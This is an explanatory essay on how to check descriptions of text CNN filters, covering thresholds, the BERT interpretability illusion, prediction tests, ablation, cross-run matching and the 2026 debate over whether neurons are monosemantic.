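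Values in the middle of the range can account for much of a filter's effect. In the ten-text example used to set a threshold, the two highest values supply only 38% of what the filter adds to the class scores, so a description of just those two phrases would leave most of the filter's contribution unexplained.

Weak responses may deserve less attention. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in the large language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They found that the model relies more on a neuron's strong activations, and that descriptions of those are also more precise. These results don't show where the cut-off for weak responses lies in a text CNN, and the thresholding experiment that might have shown it lacked a random control.

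### Repeating the reading on a second corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, give the classic example of misleading top phrases. They collected the sentences from three sources that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Each source's list looked convincing by itself, but the lists showed different patterns. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia passages began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag.

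Pairs of annotators looked for a pattern in lists of ten sentences, without being told which lists were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and in only 14% of the random lists. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

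Part of their explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the kind of sentence found furthest along a direction differs between collections.

Something similar could happen with text filters. *Terrible*, *horrible* and *lousy* have similar embeddings after training on film reviews, so a slot that gives one of them a high score will usually give the others high scores too, even if its weights are random. A coherent list of phrases is therefore weak evidence that training shaped the filter. It would be easy to make the same lists for filters with random weights and for random mixtures of the trained filters, and have people judge all the lists together. The trained filters may well do better than BERT's neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues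 studied BERT's final output vector, where no function like ReLU acts on each number separately, so there is less reason to expect single neurons to be special.

An untrained network also gives a baseline for accuracy. One could freeze the filters at their random starting weights and train only the final layer. If that classifier were nearly as accurate as the original, the original's accuracy would be weak evidence of what its filters had learned.

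The threshold from the first corpus helps in interpreting the filter's top phrases in the second. Every corpus has a highest-scoring phrase, even if none reaches the threshold. In that case, the top phrases are accidental n-grams and don't contradict the description. Phrases that pass the threshold but don't fit the description do count against it. The Yelp filter's "go wrong" is a likely example, because in requests for computer repairs the phrase probably describes actual faults. As with the "year old" filter, this is a problem only if the classifier will have to handle such texts.

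Another option, though not a substitute for reading the weaker responses, is to start with a varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and drew the examples for each set from at least two of its parts. The paper argues that this makes the illusion less likely, but it doesn't examine neurons outside their highest activation range.

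### Predicting scores from the description

A description can fit every phrase on a list and still be too vague to predict anything. A researcher can test this by giving the description and some new n-grams to a person or language model that has never seen the filter, and asking which n-grams will score higher. The predictions are easy to check because the network can score any n-gram.

For example, "detects satisfied customers" fits the top phrases of the Elec filter with the fixed penalty for *not* well, but this check shows that the description is wrong. It implies that "'m not upset" will score higher than "'m really upset", but "'m not upset" scores lower. The description "adds points for confident praise and subtracts them for *not*, whatever follows" implies the correct order.

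Tigges and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on their language model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to decide whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another test, a model predicted the activations word by word. Where activations were high, replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

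These results are much better than Paulo and Belrose's on a small language model. But random text makes an easier test than near misses, since it usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

Even 95% accuracy would not be enough to predict what a text filter pools. A 200-word review contains 198 three-word n-grams. If a reader wrongly accepted 5% of those that don't pass the threshold, there would be about ten false alarms per review, and one is enough to make the predicted pooled value wrong. If 1% of n-grams pass and the reader recognised 95% of them, only 16% of the n-grams the reader accepted would actually pass.

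A good test set would mix passing n-grams, near misses and ordinary n-grams, all from texts that the author of the description didn't use. Readers should also try to predict the filter's scores from the description of a different filter for the same class. If they can predict the scores of a filter for broken products as well from "complaints about sound quality" as from the filter's own description, both descriptions probably work only because they mention something negative.

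Tigges and colleagues also used their descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. I wouldn't use this as a test for a text filter, because "crt holding cm" would pass it easily.

### Removing the filter

A filter can be described correctly even if it hardly affects any decision. In a standard TextCNN, we can easily calculate how much removing a filter changes each text's class scores. The change should be largest in texts that contain the phrases in the description. If it is just as large in other texts, the description is incomplete.

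The effect of removing a filter needs a comparison, because removing any filter changes some predictions. A filter picked at random from the whole network may be much weaker than the one under test, so it is fairer to pick from filters with the same class identity and a similar average contribution. A network of ten filters is small enough that each filter can be removed in turn. The final layer should stay fixed throughout.

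A description of a filter can be correct even if changing the filter doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though each of those neurons generally represents a concept related to the fact. Text filters can be redundant in the same way.

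### Matching filters across training runs

All the checks so far apply to one trained network. If someone retrains it from a different random starting point, the filter may not reappear. The description would still be correct for the first network, but it would be a poor basis for saying what text CNNs learn from a particular kind of data.

Retraining can change the order and scale of the filters without changing what they do, so a comparison has to ignore both. Godfrey and colleagues run two networks on the same inputs and put each unit's values in a column. They scale every column to length 1 and then look for the one-to-one matching that makes the columns most similar:

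$$\mu = 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{d}}\,\min_P \lVert \tilde{X} - \tilde{Y}P \rVert$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ hold the scaled columns of the two networks, $P$ reorders the columns, and $d$ is the number of units. For small image CNNs trained from different random starts, $\mu$ was 0.62 in an early layer and 0.44 in a later one. If $\bar{r}$ is the average cosine similarity between matched columns, then $\mu = 1-\sqrt{(1-\bar{r})/2}$, so these values correspond to average similarities of about 0.71 and 0.38.

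They also connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. When the connection could only reorder and rescale channels, the combined network lost less than about 10 points of accuracy at all but one layer they tried. When it could mix channels freely, the loss nearly disappeared. Units in different networks are therefore related, but they aren't simply the same units in a different order.

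For text filters, the natural columns to use are the pooled values. Subtracting each filter's average first would help, because pooled values are never negative, and columns of non-negative numbers look similar even when they are unrelated. Text length can also make the pooled values of unrelated filters rise and fall together. Comparing the trained filters with those of an untrained network would show how much of the similarity comes from these effects.

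One-to-one matching can also make a stable result look unstable. Suppose a second network has one filter for intensified praise and another for "go wrong". The Yelp filter that combines them would match neither very well, even though the second network learned both patterns. It makes sense to match clusters as well as filters, by checking whether the n-grams in each cluster pass the threshold of some filter in the other network.

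Filters are probably easier to match between two text CNNs than between two image networks, if both text CNNs start from the same pretrained embeddings. Text CNNs also take little compute to train, so training ten would be practical. A description could then include how many of the ten networks had a filter for the same phrases.

### Do single units have one meaning?

Researchers disagree about how often a unit has a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argues that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and this became the standard view. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders for this reason.

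In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire rejected that explanation, which he had helped develop. The best-known example of a mixed neuron, in an image network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

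*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that branch out during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and eventually "do it yourself".

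Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how far down the range of activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. *I Can See Everything* (2026), a commentary on the essay, points out that the often-quoted jump from 1.7% to 90% interpretable neurons doesn't compare like with like. A closer comparison gives a smaller but still large improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

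Other recent work also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, report that most neurons have one function or a clearly dominant one, though they accept that some are mixed.

The number of neurons one would have to read is a separate problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token if the prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The post doesn't test the 90% estimate.

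Shone and Dunlap instead examine what a neuron adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron added the name *John* in response to questions about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. Judged only by the questions it responded to, the neuron would look like an arbitrary mixture.

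All of this evidence comes from transformers and image networks, so it isn't enough to determine how often text filters are mixed. It does show that the answer depends on how "mixed" is defined. The Yelp filter has one function if we judge it by its output, which supports the positive class, but at least two if we judge it by the phrases that activate it. Every filter in a standard TextCNN has only one function by the first definition, so that definition can't help anyone find the filter that will incorrectly support the positive class in response to "was wrong".
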